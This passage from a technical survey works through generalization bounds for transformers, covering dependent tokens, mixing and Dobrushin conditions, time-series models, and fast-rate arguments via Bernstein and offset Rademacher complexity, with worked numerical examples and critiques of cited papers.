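where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the outcome with and without treatment, for people with the same characteristics. If treated outcomes vary twice as much, two thirds of these people should receive treatment. The standard deviations are unknown at the start, so the Bayesian procedure that the transformer imitates (the teacher) estimates them from the results so far. Pretraining again uses maximum likelihood.

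Here the log-loss is easy to bound, because the design keeps every assignment probability between η and 1 − η. The loss is then at most log(1/η), or 3.0 for η = 0.05. The experiment needs such limits anyway, since the final estimate divides by the assignment probabilities. The earlier argument from Hoeffding's inequality and a single net therefore applies, and it gives what statisticians call an oracle inequality, a comparison with the best model in the class:

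R(θ̂) ≤ inf R(θ) + C·log(1/η)·√([Õ(p) + log(1/ξ)]/n).

This route is simpler than the Hellinger argument but gives a weaker result. If the class contains the teacher's policy, the excess log-loss is at least twice the mean squared error of the assignment probabilities. A bound of order 1/√n on the excess log-loss therefore gives a bound of order n^(−1/4) on the typical error in the probabilities, while the Hellinger argument gives n^(−1/2).

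Li and Simchi-Levi do not convert this inequality into a bound on the quality of the experiment. But an imitation error does less harm here than in a bandit problem, because the assignment probabilities the transformer used are known and the final estimate corrects for them. A poor allocation therefore mainly makes the estimate less precise.

In simulated experiments with 256 participants each, an eight-layer transformer's assignments approached Neyman allocation almost exactly as fast as the teacher's for about the first 100 participants. After that, the teacher kept improving, while the transformer levelled off with an imitation gap of about 0.04. The training histories had up to 512 participants, so the levelling off cannot be explained by test experiments being longer than those seen in training.

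The transformer had learned to respond to variance. When the researchers increased the spread of outcomes in the treatment group without changing the averages, the probability of treatment rose in 95.6 per cent of cases. The same change in the control group lowered it in 99.8 per cent of cases. However, a linear probe could not recover the means and second moments, which the teacher computes first, from the network's internal states. The transformer constructed in their proof computes these quantities explicitly, so the trained one seems to work differently.

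The gain in precision is less certain. In 100 simulated experiments on environments outside the training distribution, the mean squared error of the estimated effect was lower than with equal assignment by a factor of 1.10 or 1.26, depending on the final estimation method. Exact Neyman allocation would have lowered it by a factor of 1.15 or 1.43. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, each mean squared error has a standard error of about 14 per cent, so the factor of 1.10 could easily be due to chance unless the compared designs shared much of their randomness.

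## Tokens and time series that are not independent

A language model that trains on n documents of T tokens each makes about nT predictions, and its training loss is the average over all of them. The bounds so far treat each document as one sample, so the sample size is n. If every prediction counted as an independent sample, an error of order 1/√n would fall to order 1/√(nT). For documents of 1,000 tokens, this would reduce the error by a factor of about 32.

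The effective sample size is not nT in general. Suppose that each sequence is a single random token repeated T times, and that a model predicts every token without using the context. Its T losses on each sequence are equal, so the average of all nT losses estimates the expected loss no more accurately than n sequences of length 1 would.

For a fixed θ, one can calculate how much a longer sequence is worth. Let each loss have variance σ², and let r_k be the correlation between two losses k positions apart in the same sequence. The average of all nT losses then has variance

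(σ²/(nT))·[1 + 2·Σ (1 − k/T)·r_k], summed over k = 1, …, T − 1.

The bracket is 1 for independent tokens and T for repeated ones. If r_k = 0.9ᵏ, the bracket is about 19, so a sequence of 1,000 tokens is equivalent to about 53 independent ones. The error is still of order 1/√(nT), but with a larger constant.

A hidden task causes correlation that does not fade with the distance between tokens. Suppose the task accounts for a share v of the variance, and the rest is independent from token to token. The average over n sequences of T tokens then has variance (σ²/n)·(v + (1 − v)/T). With v = 0.1, a sequence of any length is worth at most 10 independent tokens.

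### Treating the sequence as the sample

The safest method is to define the loss of a sequence as the average of its T losses. The sequences are independent, so the earlier proofs remain valid whatever the dependence between tokens. The error is of order 1/√n.

A better rate requires a proof that this average fluctuates less than a single loss does. When tokens are independent, the proof uses the fact that exponential moments of independent variables multiply. When tokens within a sequence are dependent, martingales, mixing times and Dobrushin's condition each provide a substitute for this step. Applying the same substitute to the difference of two losses makes the chaining step valid for dependent tokens, and the covering argument needs no change.

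### Martingale differences

Let ℓₜ be the loss on token t, and subtract its expected value given the earlier tokens:

Dₜ = ℓₜ − E(ℓₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁).

Given the past, Dₜ has mean zero, which makes it a martingale difference. If |Dₜ| ≤ c, one can bound E exp(s·ΣDₜ) by averaging over the last token first, with all earlier ones fixed. This gives a factor of at most exp(s²c²/2). Repeating the step for each earlier token gives the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality,

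P(|(1/T)·ΣDₜ| ≥ u) ≤ 2·exp(−Tu²/(2c²)).

The inequality holds without any assumption about how quickly dependence on the past decays. But it compares the training loss with the expected loss on the histories that occurred, rather than with the population risk, which averages over new histories. In the example of repeated tokens, Dₜ is zero after the first token because no randomness remains, but the average loss still varies between sequences.

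One can bound the population risk by applying the inequality to f, the average loss over the whole sequence. The differences are the changes in the expected value of f as each token becomes known, and they add up to f − E f. For an error of order 1/√T, each change must be of order 1/T. This fails if every token is a copy of the first, because the first change is then of order 1.

In 2023, Yingcong Li and colleagues used such an argument for in-context learning, with algorithmic stability to control the changes. In their argument, as summarised in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024), replacing one example in a history of length t changes the next loss by at most order 1/t, so it changes the average over T predictions by at most order (log T)/T.

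This argument still works for a model that sees only the last S examples. Changing one example can change each loss whose window contains it by order 1/S. Only about S windows contain it, so the total change is of order 1 and the average changes by order 1/T. Liu and colleagues object that the argument fails here, but they mistakenly put the change in the average at order 1/S, which would give an error that grows with T.

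### Mixing of Markov chains

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. The mixing time measures how long the starting state keeps noticeably affecting the distribution of later states. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The mixing time τ(δ) is the smallest k such that, for any two current states, the distributions of the state k steps later are at most δ apart in total variation distance.

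McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from sums to functions of many independent variables. If changing token t changes a function f by at most cₜ, then f differs from its mean by u or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2u²/Σcₜ²). Daniel Paulin proved a version for Markov chains in 2015, in which the exponent becomes −2u²/(τ_min·Σcₜ²), where

τ_min = min over δ of τ(δ)·((2 − δ)/(1 − δ))².

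For an average of T bounded losses, each cₜ is of order 1/T, so T dependent tokens count as about T/τ_min independent ones.

Suppose each token is 0 or 1 and repeats the previous one with probability 0.95. The distance after k steps and the correlation between tokens k positions apart are both 0.9ᵏ. τ_min is about 59, reached at k = 6. In the inequality, 1,000 tokens are therefore equivalent to about 17 independent ones, although the variance formula gives about 53.

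Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, apply this inequality to language models. All n sequences come from one process, in which each token depends on at most the previous ρ tokens. There is no hidden task, so a longer sequence can do the same work as more sequences. They prove that the population risk exceeds the training loss, on average, by at most

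(2B(1 + 2ρ) + log W)·√(τ_min·I/(2nT)).

Here B bounds the size of the model's output scores, W is the vocabulary size, and I is the mutual information between the training data and the learned weights. The factor ρ appears because changing one token affects its own loss and the losses of up to ρ later tokens.

A second version treats the last ρ tokens as the state of the chain. This removes ρ from the factor in front, but each token stays in the state for ρ steps, so the mixing time is at least ρ and the bound grows at least as fast as √ρ. For B = 10, W = 50,000 and ρ = 100, the factor in front falls from about 4,030 to 31. The second version therefore gives a smaller bound unless its τ_min is more than about 17,000 times that of the first.

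The mutual information I replaces the logarithm of the covering number, but it can be infinite when a deterministic algorithm chooses real-valued weights. Kavian and colleagues therefore also allow a compressed copy of the weights, which adds a small error. For example, one could round the weights to the nearest point of an ε-net. The mutual information for the rounded weights is at most log Cov(Θ, ε), and for a b₁-Lipschitz loss the rounding changes the gap by at most 2b₁ε. This gives the single-net bound in expectation, with nT/τ_min in place of n.

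Longer contexts lowered both training and test loss in experiments on short stories and on hourly data from an electrical transformer. Training loss usually fell more, which widened the gap between the two. For the hourly data, history beyond about 24 hours gave no statistically supported improvement in prediction.

Treating recent values as one state also allows learning from a single long path. Limmer, Kratsios and colleagues (2024) base their guarantees on this approach in *Higher-Order Transformer Derivative Estimates for Explicit Pathwise Learning Guarantees*. The process need not be a Markov chain, as long as the vector of its most recent values forms one. With only one path (n = 1), all the averaging is over time, so the path must eventually visit every kind of behaviour that matters for the population risk.

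### Dobrushin's condition

Dobrushin's condition, from a 1968 paper on random fields, does not need an order in time. The influence of variable j on variable i is the largest total variation distance by which the distribution of xᵢ, given all the other variables, can move when only xⱼ changes. The Dobrushin coefficient α is the largest total influence on any one variable,

α = max over i of Σⱼ (influence of j on i),

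and the condition is α < 1. McDiarmid's inequality then holds with the exponent −(1 − α)u²/(2·Σcₜ²). Compared with the exponent for independent variables, this divides the effective length by 4/(1 − α).

In the earlier chain of zeros and ones, each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.6. If both neighbours of a token are 1, the token is 1 with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.692. If its neighbours differ, the probability is 0.5. Each neighbour therefore has influence 0.192, and more distant tokens have none once the neighbours are fixed. Adding the two neighbours' influences gives α = 0.385.

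Some theorems require a stronger condition on a coefficient α_log, which measures influence by probability ratios. For this chain, α_log is the log-odds of repeating. The table compares the factors by which dependence divides the effective length.

| Chance of repeating | True factor, from the variance | Mixing, τ_min | Dobrushin, 4/(1 − α) | α_log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 0.41 |
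| 0.7 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 12.9 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 12.3 | 34 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 59 | 724 | 2.94 |

For strongly dependent tokens, Dobrushin's condition gives a much weaker result than mixing. A theorem that requires α_log < ½ excludes this chain when the chance of repeating exceeds 0.62.

### Forecasting models for time series

*Transformers and Their Roles as Time Series Foundation Models* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses Dobrushin's condition in a pretraining bound for MOIRAI, a forecasting transformer. MOIRAI places several related series end to end in one sequence. Its attention heads add one learned number to the score between two tokens from the same series, and another to the score between two tokens from different series.

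Wu and colleagues first show that an attention layer can copy the previous q values of a series into each token. Forecasting the next value from the last q is then ordinary regression on examples in the context, so the gradient-descent construction of Bai and colleagues applies.

For pretraining, they draw n processes from a distribution π and observe one series of length T from each. If α_log < ½, the excess risk of the empirical minimiser is at most of order

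(B_x²/(1 − α))·√([L·(MD² + DD′)·ζ + log(1/ξ)] / n),

where B_x limits the values of the series and ζ is a logarithm of the weight norm, the clipping radius, B_x, T and the number of series. (The proof supports L² rather than L, as in the bound of Bai and colleagues.)

The proof follows the two-scale argument of Bai and colleagues and uses Dobrushin's condition to bound the tails at the centres of the covering balls. But the result does not need this condition, because the n series are independent and the average loss over each series is at most 2B_x² when the values are bounded by B_x. Treating each series as one sample gives the same rate for any dependence within a series, without the factor 1/(1 − α).

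Dobrushin's condition could have given a stronger result, in which part of the error shrinks as the series gets longer. Wu and colleagues quote a theorem of this kind for a single series, with a fluctuation of order 1/√T, but their pretraining bound does not use this improvement. For the network they construct, a longer series makes the bound worse, because each time step has its own coordinate in the tokens, so D is larger than T and the number of parameters grows at least like T².

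The condition also excludes most ordinary time series. In the paper's example, each value is w times the previous one plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the condition requires B_x² < σ² − log 2. For σ = 1, every value must be smaller than 0.55 in size, although the noise alone exceeds this 58 per cent of the time. If the values have no limit, the condition fails for every w other than zero, because moving one neighbour far enough shifts the distribution of xₜ completely. Each neighbour therefore has influence 1, and α = 2.

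The experiments used Gaussian noise without such a limit, so the theorem's assumptions did not hold. Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer MOIRAI on 100 synthetic series of 20,000 steps each. On a test series with noise variance 1, its squared error fell towards 1 as it was given more history, much as the error of least squares did. When they added a wave with a period of 30 steps, the transformers' error still came close to 1, but that of least squares did not. A model trained on four or five related series at a time also worked well on ten.

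Wu and colleagues remark that transformers can predict well where Dobrushin's condition fails, which is unsurprising because their own bound does not need the condition. But the bound does not explain the good results, because a standard transformer of this size has roughly 85 million weights, so with n = 100 the factor √(p/n) alone is about 900. The main comparison also used only one test series of 5,000 steps.

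### Hidden tasks and context windows

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, study sequences that each depend on a hidden concept, such as a topic or a task. They show that a perfectly pretrained model predicts by averaging over the possible concepts (Bayesian model averaging). With m equally likely concepts, its average log-loss over t examples exceeds that of the best single concept by at most (log m)/t. For 1,000 concepts and 20 examples, this bound is 0.35.

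For a model pretrained on finitely many sequences, they bound the total variation distance between its next-token distribution and the true one. If some transformer in the class matches the true distribution exactly, the distance is on average at most of order

√(t_mix/(nT))·(D̄·log(1 + nT·B̄) + log(1/ξ)),

where t_mix is a mixing time, B̄ is a product of weight bounds and D̄ is a measure of network size that grows with the square of the depth. Otherwise there are two more terms, one for the approximation error and one of order (t_mix/(nT))^(1/4). The proof also assumes that every token has probability at least c₀ after every history. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₀ can be at most 0.00002.

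The state of the chain is the entire history, and two histories that begin with different tokens remain different forever, so the chain never mixes. Liu and colleagues point out that t_mix is then effectively T, which reduces the effective sample size from nT to n and leaves a rate of 1/√n. D̄ is also outside the square root, so n has to be large compared with D̄², whereas in the earlier bounds n only has to be large compared with p, up to logarithms.

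Liu and colleagues avoid the growing history by giving the transformer a context window of S examples. It predicts the mean and the variance of each label from the current input and the last S examples. Given the task, the examples are independent, so the window forgets everything after S steps, and its mixing time is at most min{S, T}. From this they derive an excess risk of order

√(min{S, T}/(nT)),

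up to logarithms and quantities that depend on the network. For S = 40 and T = 1,000, this would be five times smaller than 1/√n. A shorter window improves this term but leaves fewer examples for each prediction.

However, the theorem cannot hold as stated, because the population risk averages over new tasks. If n = 1 and T grows while S stays fixed, the bound tends to zero, although the training data contain only one task. A transformer that stores this task's coefficients in its weights and ignores the context has almost the lowest possible training loss, but it does badly on nearly every other task.

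The mistake comes from treating the hidden task as known. Given the tasks, the mixing argument shows that the training loss is close to the average risk on the n training tasks. This average differs from the average over all tasks by an amount of order 1/√n, as in the example with v = 0.1. A correct bound must include this term, which longer sequences do not reduce. The experiments are consistent with this, since the transformers handled moderate changes in the task distribution only when training had covered a relatively diverse set of tasks.

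### A statistical model of text

Because Kong and colleagues count only the last prediction in each document, they avoid the question of dependent losses. The length of a document still matters, because the model has to infer the document's context from the earlier tokens. In their model of text, the probability that token w comes next is proportional to

exp(g(last r₁ tokens)·φ₁(w) + h(last r₂ tokens)·φ₂(w)).

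The embeddings φ₁ and φ₂ represent tokens as vectors of dimension m₁ and m₂. The function g describes general rules of language and is the same in every document. The function h is drawn anew for each document and describes its context. In a story set in a bar, for example, "ordered a" is more likely to precede the name of a drink.

Let β₁ and β₂ be the smoothness of g and h, with β₂ at most 1. For a suitable network size, the excess log-loss compared with a predictor that knows h is, up to logarithms, at most of order

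W/n + n^(−2β₁/(2β₁ + m₁r₁)) + T^(−2β₂/(2β₂ + (m₂ − 1)r₂)) + W^(−2β₂/(m₂ − 1)).

The terms come from learning the embeddings, learning g, estimating h from a single document, and the finite number of tokens in the vocabulary. To estimate h, the constructed transformer averages over earlier positions where the preceding tokens were similar to the current ones. Kong and colleagues prove that the direction of this average approaches that of h, even though the tokens are not independent. The direction is enough because h has a fixed length in their model.

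Suppose there are a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, with W = 50,000, m₁ = m₂ = 5, r₁ = 3, r₂ = 1 and smoothness 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the four terms are 0.00005, 0.09, 0.1 and 0.004. The error from estimating h is therefore about as large as the error from learning g, and more documents would not reduce the error from estimating h.

Nobody knows whether training on every token would improve the rate for g. Kong and colleagues consider this question less relevant because n is usually much larger than T. If nT could replace n in the second term, that term would fall from 0.09 to 0.04.

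The model describes text much less predictable than real text. If the scores are at most M in absolute value, no token can have a probability above exp(2M)/W. With W = 50,000, a probability of one half requires M to be at least 5, but the theorem treats the bounds on g and h as constants. Kong and colleagues present the model as a starting point for analysis, not as a way to generate text.

### Longer strings that reveal more

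Longer training sequences can also help because some behaviour never occurs in short ones. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies this effect for transformers that round every number to a finite set of values and have no position markers. The training data are n random strings of up to K letters from an alphabet of s letters, with a target transformer's output at every position. The trained transformer matches all of these outputs exactly.

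A finite automaton can track whether the two transformers have disagreed so far on a string. This automaton never returns to a state that it has left, so it passes through at most some number C of state changes. Until it reaches a final state, each random letter changes its state with probability at least 1/s. Let a(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials with success probability 1/s. With high probability, the two transformers then disagree on strings of any length from K upwards with a probability of at most order

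(network complexity)/(n·a(K)).

Suppose that s = 2 and C = 20. With K = 20, a(K) is about one in a million, because only a string that changes the state at every letter is certain to be informative. With K = 40, a(K) is 0.56. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of about 590,000, while any further increase reduces it by less than a factor of 2. The sample size is still the number of strings, but the bound requires fewer of them because each longer string is far more likely to be informative.

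The general formulas for C give very large values, and one grows exponentially with the head dimension, so they do not predict how long training strings must be in practice. Henry and colleagues trained transformers on a simple formal language and tested them on strings five times longer than those in training. For the same total number of training tokens, using fewer but longer strings could give much higher accuracy.

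## When the error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n

Most of the bounds so far fall like 1/√n. A bound on sup|X(θ)| cannot fall faster, because X fluctuates by that much even at a single fixed parameter. But the excess risk of the empirical minimiser θ̂ over the best parameter θ₀ is at most the difference X(θ₀) − X(θ̂). Bounding this difference by 2·sup|X(θ)| takes the worst case over all of Θ, although θ̂ is usually close to the best parameter. If θ̂ and θ₀ make nearly the same predictions, their losses on each sample are nearly equal, and most of the error cancels in the difference.

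Estimating a mean shows how large this effect is. Suppose we predict a random number y, with mean μ and variance σ², by a constant t, and the loss is (t − y)². The empirical minimiser is the sample average ȳ. Its excess risk is (ȳ − μ)², which is σ²/n on average. For any t,

X(μ) − X(t) = 2(t − μ)(ȳ − μ).

With σ = ½ and n = 10,000, ȳ − μ is typically about 0.005. The difference is then about 0.01 at t = μ + 1, but only 0.00005 at t = ȳ.

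### A variance that shrinks with the excess risk

The same thing happens for squared loss in general, if labels and predictions lie between −B_y and B_y. (The factor ½ in the loss is left out until the numerical comparison below.) Let f₀(x) = E(y | x) be the regression function, which is the best possible predictor. The excess loss of another predictor f on one sample is

g = (f(x) − y)² − (f₀(x) − y)² = (f(x) − f₀(x))·(f(x) + f₀(x) − 2y).

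Its mean is E(f − f₀)², because y − f₀(x) has mean zero given x. The second factor is at most 4B_y in size, so

Var g ≤ E g² ≤ 16B_y²·E(f − f₀)² = 16B_y²·E g.

Statisticians call such a bound, of the variance by a constant times the mean, a Bernstein condition. It makes Bernstein's inequality much stronger than Hoeffding's. For n independent variables with mean zero, variance at most v and size at most b, the average is at most √(2vt/n) + 2bt/(3n) in absolute value, with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−t). Write G for E g and Ĝ for the average of g over the training samples. Then

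|Ĝ − G| ≤ √(32B_y²·G·t/n) + 16B_y²·t/(3n) ≤ G/2 + 22B_y²·t/n.

The last step uses √(uv) ≤ (u + v)/2. Suppose the class has m members, including f₀. A union bound with t = log(2m/ξ) makes the inequality true for all of them. The empirical minimiser has training loss no higher than that of f₀, so its Ĝ is at most 0 and its excess risk is at most 44B_y²·log(2m/ξ)/n.

If a predictor has excess risk G, the difference between its training loss and that of f₀ has fluctuations of order √(G/n). These can exceed G only if G is at most of order 1/n, so a predictor with much larger excess risk is unlikely to have a lower training loss than f₀.

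### Where 1/√n returns

The argument can fail if the class does not contain the regression function. Let y be 1 with probability (1 + δ)/2 and −1 otherwise, and let the class contain only the constant predictors 1 and −1. The regression function is the constant δ. If δ > 0, the better predictor is 1, and the excess loss of the other is 4y. This has mean 4δ, but its variance approaches 16 as δ approaches 0.

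Take δ = 1/√n. More than half of the labels are then −1 with a probability of about 16 per cent, in which case empirical risk minimisation picks the wrong constant. Its expected excess risk is about 0.63/√n. No other rule for choosing between the two constants has a worst-case error of smaller order, because n labels cannot reliably distinguish δ = 1/√n from δ = −1/√n. (For any fixed δ other than zero, the error falls exponentially fast, but for every n there is some δ with an error of order 1/√n.)

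Allowing every constant between −1 and 1 solves the problem. The empirical minimiser is then ȳ, and its excess risk over the best constant is about 1/n. The same is true of any convex class, meaning one that contains all weighted averages of its members. Let f₁ be the best member. Moving slightly from f₁ towards another member f cannot lower the risk, so E(f − f₁)(f₁ − y) ≥ 0. Expanding the squares shows that the excess risk of f over f₁ is at least E(f − f₁)². The variance bound then holds with f₁ in place of f₀, even if the regression function is outside the class.

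Transformers of a fixed size do not form a convex class, because averaging the predictions of two networks generally takes a larger network. *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity* (2017) points out that empirical risk minimisation is not optimal for squared loss on non-convex classes. To get a 1/n rate for transformers trained by empirical risk minimisation, one therefore normally compares them with the regression function.

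### From finitely many models to a transformer

Ahmed and Yang do this in their pretraining theorem, where f₀ is the Bayes predictor. Suppose the network's output has length at most R₃ and the target has length at most B_Z, and let B* be the larger of R₃ + B_Z and 2B_Z. (If both limits equal B_y, then B* = 2B_y.) Let r be the radius of the parameter set and Λ the Lipschitz constant of the output in the parameters. Let n be the number of tasks and p the number of parameters, which they call M and P. The proof has four steps.

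1. A net in the parameter set gives a net of radius u for the network functions, with at most (1 + 2rΛ/u)ᵖ points.
2. Bernstein's inequality and a union bound give |Ĝ − G| ≤ G/2 + 16B*²·t/n at every net point, where t is the logarithm of 2/ξ times the number of points.
3. Moving from a net point to any network within distance u changes G and Ĝ by at most 2B*u each. The inequality therefore holds for every network in the class, with an extra 5B*u on the right.
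4. Choosing u = B*/n makes the extra term 5B*²/n, which is smaller than the rest.

With probability at least 1 − ξ, the empirical minimiser f̂ then satisfies

G(f̂) ≤ 3·inf G(f) + C·(B*²/n)·[p·log(e + n·rΛ/B*) + log(2/ξ)],

plus twice the optimisation error if training stops early. The log-diameter term is still there, in the form of log(rΛ/B*). As before, depth enters both through p and through the logarithm. The logarithm now also contains n, because the theorem uses one-step discretisation. The earlier single-net bound had an extra ½·log n, but here the discretisation error has to be of order 1/n instead of 1/√n, so the extra term is a full log n. For the 2¹⁹ tasks in Ahmed and Yang's largest pretraining set, that is 13.2.

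The factor 3 comes from comparing f̂ with a predictor that may lie outside the class. Let a be the smallest value of G in the class. The theorem then allows f̂ to be worse than the best network by 2a, however large n is. Keeping the square root in Bernstein's inequality instead of splitting it gives a better comparison. Write q for the expression in square brackets. Up to constants, the excess risk over the best network is then at most

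B*·√(a·q/n) + B*²·q/n.

So the 1/√n term returns, multiplied by √a. In the example with two constants, a is close to 1, and the first term dominates. The theorem is therefore most useful when a construction shows that a is small.

In-context linear regression is such a case, provided that the tasks really are linear. The construction of Bai and colleagues then has a risk within order dσ²/N of the Bayes risk. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new pretraining error is κ_c²d²/n, which falls to dσ²/N when

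n = κ_c²·d·N/σ².

For κ_c = 1, d = 20, N = 200 and σ = 0.5, this is 16,000 sequences, compared with 640,000 from the 1/√n bound.

### The two rates in the 12-layer example

The table compares the two bounds on the excess risk of the earlier 12-layer transformer. We keep the same settings, set unknown constants to 1, restore the factor ½ and assume that the class contains the Bayes predictor. The excess risk is at most 2.

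| Sequences n | Bound of order 1/√n | Bound of order 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 19.2 million | 29 | 29 |
| 1 billion | 4.0 | 0.56 |
| 10 billion | 1.3 | 0.056 |
| 100 billion | 0.40 | 0.0057 |

The faster rate does not improve the bound for the experiment, where n is 19.2 million sequences. Ignoring constants, a bound of order q/n is smaller than one of order √(q/n) only when n exceeds q, and here q is about 270 million.

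The 1/√n bound also has smaller constants. Ahmed and Yang's proof puts a constant of 128 in front of p·log(e + n·rΛ/B*), while Hoeffding's inequality with a single net has small explicit constants. With these values, the 1/n bound becomes smaller only at about 2.5 trillion sequences, where both bounds are about 0.03. Tightening two loose steps in the proof, one in the Bernstein inequality and one in the logarithm, lowers the crossing point to about 70 billion sequences, where both are about 0.17.

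### Local and offset Rademacher complexity

Local Rademacher complexity measures the complexity of the class near the best predictor, instead of treating each net point separately. It is the largest signed mean over differences f − f₀ whose root mean square is at most some radius s. For p parameters, this is typically of order s·√(p/n). The excess risk is of order s² at the radius where s·√(p/n) = s². This radius is s = √(p/n), so the excess risk is of order p/n.

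The proof combines one of Talagrand's concentration inequalities with the Bernstein condition. Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2022) explain in *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* that this approach mainly suits convex classes and methods that output a member of the class.

Offset Rademacher complexity puts the localisation into the definition. Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, define it for independent data as

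E sup (1/n)·Σ [εᵢ·h(xᵢ) − c·h(xᵢ)²],

where the supremum runs over the functions h in a class, the εᵢ are independent random signs and c is a positive constant. When h is large, the quadratic term outweighs the random one, so functions far from zero do not contribute.

For linear functions h(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, we can calculate the complexity exactly. In one dimension, the sum inside the supremum is w·Σεᵢxᵢ − c·w²·Σxᵢ². Its maximum over w is (Σεᵢxᵢ)²/(4c·Σxᵢ²), which has mean 1/(4c). In p dimensions the mean is p/(4c) if the inputs span the space, so the complexity is p/(4cn). This expression contains no logarithm or diameter, even though w can be arbitrarily large.

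For a finite class of m functions, the complexity is at most log m/(2cn). To see this, fix h and average over the signs:

E exp(2c·Σ[εᵢ·h(xᵢ) − c·h(xᵢ)²]) ≤ exp(Σ[2c²·h(xᵢ)² − 2c²·h(xᵢ)²]) = 1.

The argument for finite maxima used in chaining then gives the result. It needs no variance condition, because the quadratic term cancels the variance.

The quadratic term has to come from the estimator. In a convex class, a version of Pythagoras' theorem shows that the training loss of the empirical minimiser f̂ is lower than that of any other member h by at least the average of (f̂(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ))² over the training points. Setting h to the best member f₁ lets us subtract this average when bounding the excess risk. Part of it cancels the population average of (f̂ − f₁)², and the rest becomes the quadratic term in the offset complexity.

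For a non-convex class, Liang and colleagues use Audibert's star estimator. It first finds the empirical minimiser, then minimises the training loss again over all weighted averages of that minimiser and one other member of the class. The same inequality holds with a factor of 1/18. In the example with two constants, the star estimator is ȳ. For transformers, it would be a weighted average of two networks' predictions.

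A small average excess risk is less reassuring for such estimators, because their excess risk can be negative and large gains can cancel large losses. In the example, ȳ beats the better of the two original constants by about 1. Kanade and colleagues cite two methods for linear regression that are optimal on average but whose excess risk exceeds a fixed constant with a fixed probability. Their own bounds hold with high probability, under a geometric condition on the estimator that replaces the Bernstein condition. *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation* (2021) extends the method beyond squared loss, for example to logistic regression, where standard procedures do not reach the fast rate.

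Liang and colleagues also combine offset complexity with chaining, much as in the two-scale proof. For p parameters, the best radius for the balls is about √(p/n), and the bound contains ½·log(n/p) instead of log n. In richer classes, where the metric entropy at radius ε grows like ε^(−k), the rate is n^(−2/(2+k)) for k < 2 and n^(−1/k) for k > 2. At k = 2, the rate is 1/√n with an extra logarithm, so localisation gives no improvement.

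### Offset complexity for transformers

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, apply offset complexity to softmax transformers that read their prediction from one special token. For a loss with slope at most s, they bound the expected excess risk by

(2K/n)·(1 + log E Cov(δ)) + 8sδ,

plus an approximation error. Here Cov(δ) is the covering number of the network functions on the training inputs, and δ can be any positive radius. For one layer with one head, K is 2s times the sum of the comparator's bound and the largest possible output of the network. With H heads, the output part is H times as large. In their multi-layer networks, normalisation limits the output whatever the depth, so depth enters only through the covering number. If log Cov(δ) is of order p·log(1/δ), then δ = 1/n gives a rate of 1/n up to a logarithm.

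The proof has a gap, however, because it assumes that the excess loss g is never negative. The assumption gives g² ≤ K·g and so amounts to a variance condition. With noisy labels, g is negative whenever the noise makes the loss of f smaller than that of the comparator. The proof uses nothing specific to transformers, so it would also give a rate of 1/n for the class of two constant functions, where the true error is of order 1/√n. For squared loss with the regression function as comparator, the argument from Bernstein's inequality still gives 1/n.

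Li and colleagues then bound the covering number in two ways. The first assumes that the weight matrices have low rank r and that the log-covering number is of order r times a logarithm. But a d × d matrix of rank r has r(2d − r) free parameters, and a fine covering has to account for all of them. With d = 64 and r = 8, that is 960 parameters, compared with 4,096 for a full matrix, so low rank improves the bound much less than their formula implies.

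The second way limits the sum of the absolute values of each matrix's entries. The covering lemma gives a log-covering number of γ³/δ², where γ combines the norms over all layers. The theorem uses log(γ³/δ²) instead, and its rate of 1/n depends on this extra logarithm. With the lemma's value, the best δ gives a rate of only n^(−1/3). Chaining would improve this to 1/√n up to a logarithmic factor, as in the case k = 2.

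To allow unbounded inputs, Li and colleagues shorten any input longer than a threshold τ. For sub-Gaussian inputs, the resulting error falls like exp(−τ²/(2ν²)), where ν measures the spread of the inputs. A threshold of order √(log n) is therefore enough, and for a one-layer network it adds only logarithmic factors to the bound.

For heavy-tailed inputs, they assume that the probability of a length above x is at most of order x^(−β), with β > 2, and use a loss that limits the influence of outliers. Shortening the inputs to length at most τ adds an error of order τ^(2−β), while the main term for one layer grows like τ/n. The two terms are equal at τ = n^(1/(β−1)), which gives their stated rate of n^(−(β−2)/(β−1)). Their stated threshold, n^(1/(β−2)), does not match this rate. The rate is better than 1/√n only if β > 3. In normalised multi-layer networks, the factor multiplying 1/n does not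 grow with τ, so the same calculation would give 1/n up to logarithms.

Even if the error falls as 1/n for a fixed network, learning can be slow if the network has to grow with the data. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (He, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical error of order D⁴·log n/n for a transformer with D blocks of fixed width. The proof uses a VC-dimension bound that holds for weights of any size, so no log-diameter term appears. In the earlier bounds, p and the log-diameter would each contribute one factor of D, giving D² instead of D⁴.

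However, the transformer that He and colleagues construct separates some inputs by exponentially small gaps, which later layers must magnify, so its log-diameter would be very large. It uses up to order ε^(−d/α) blocks to approximate an α-Hölder function of d variables within ε. Balancing the two errors gives a rate of n^(−α/(2d+α)), up to a logarithm. For d = 20 and α = 1, this is n^(−1/41), compared with n^(−1/11) for Shi and Liao's two-layer construction.

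## Bounds based on weight norms instead of parameter counts

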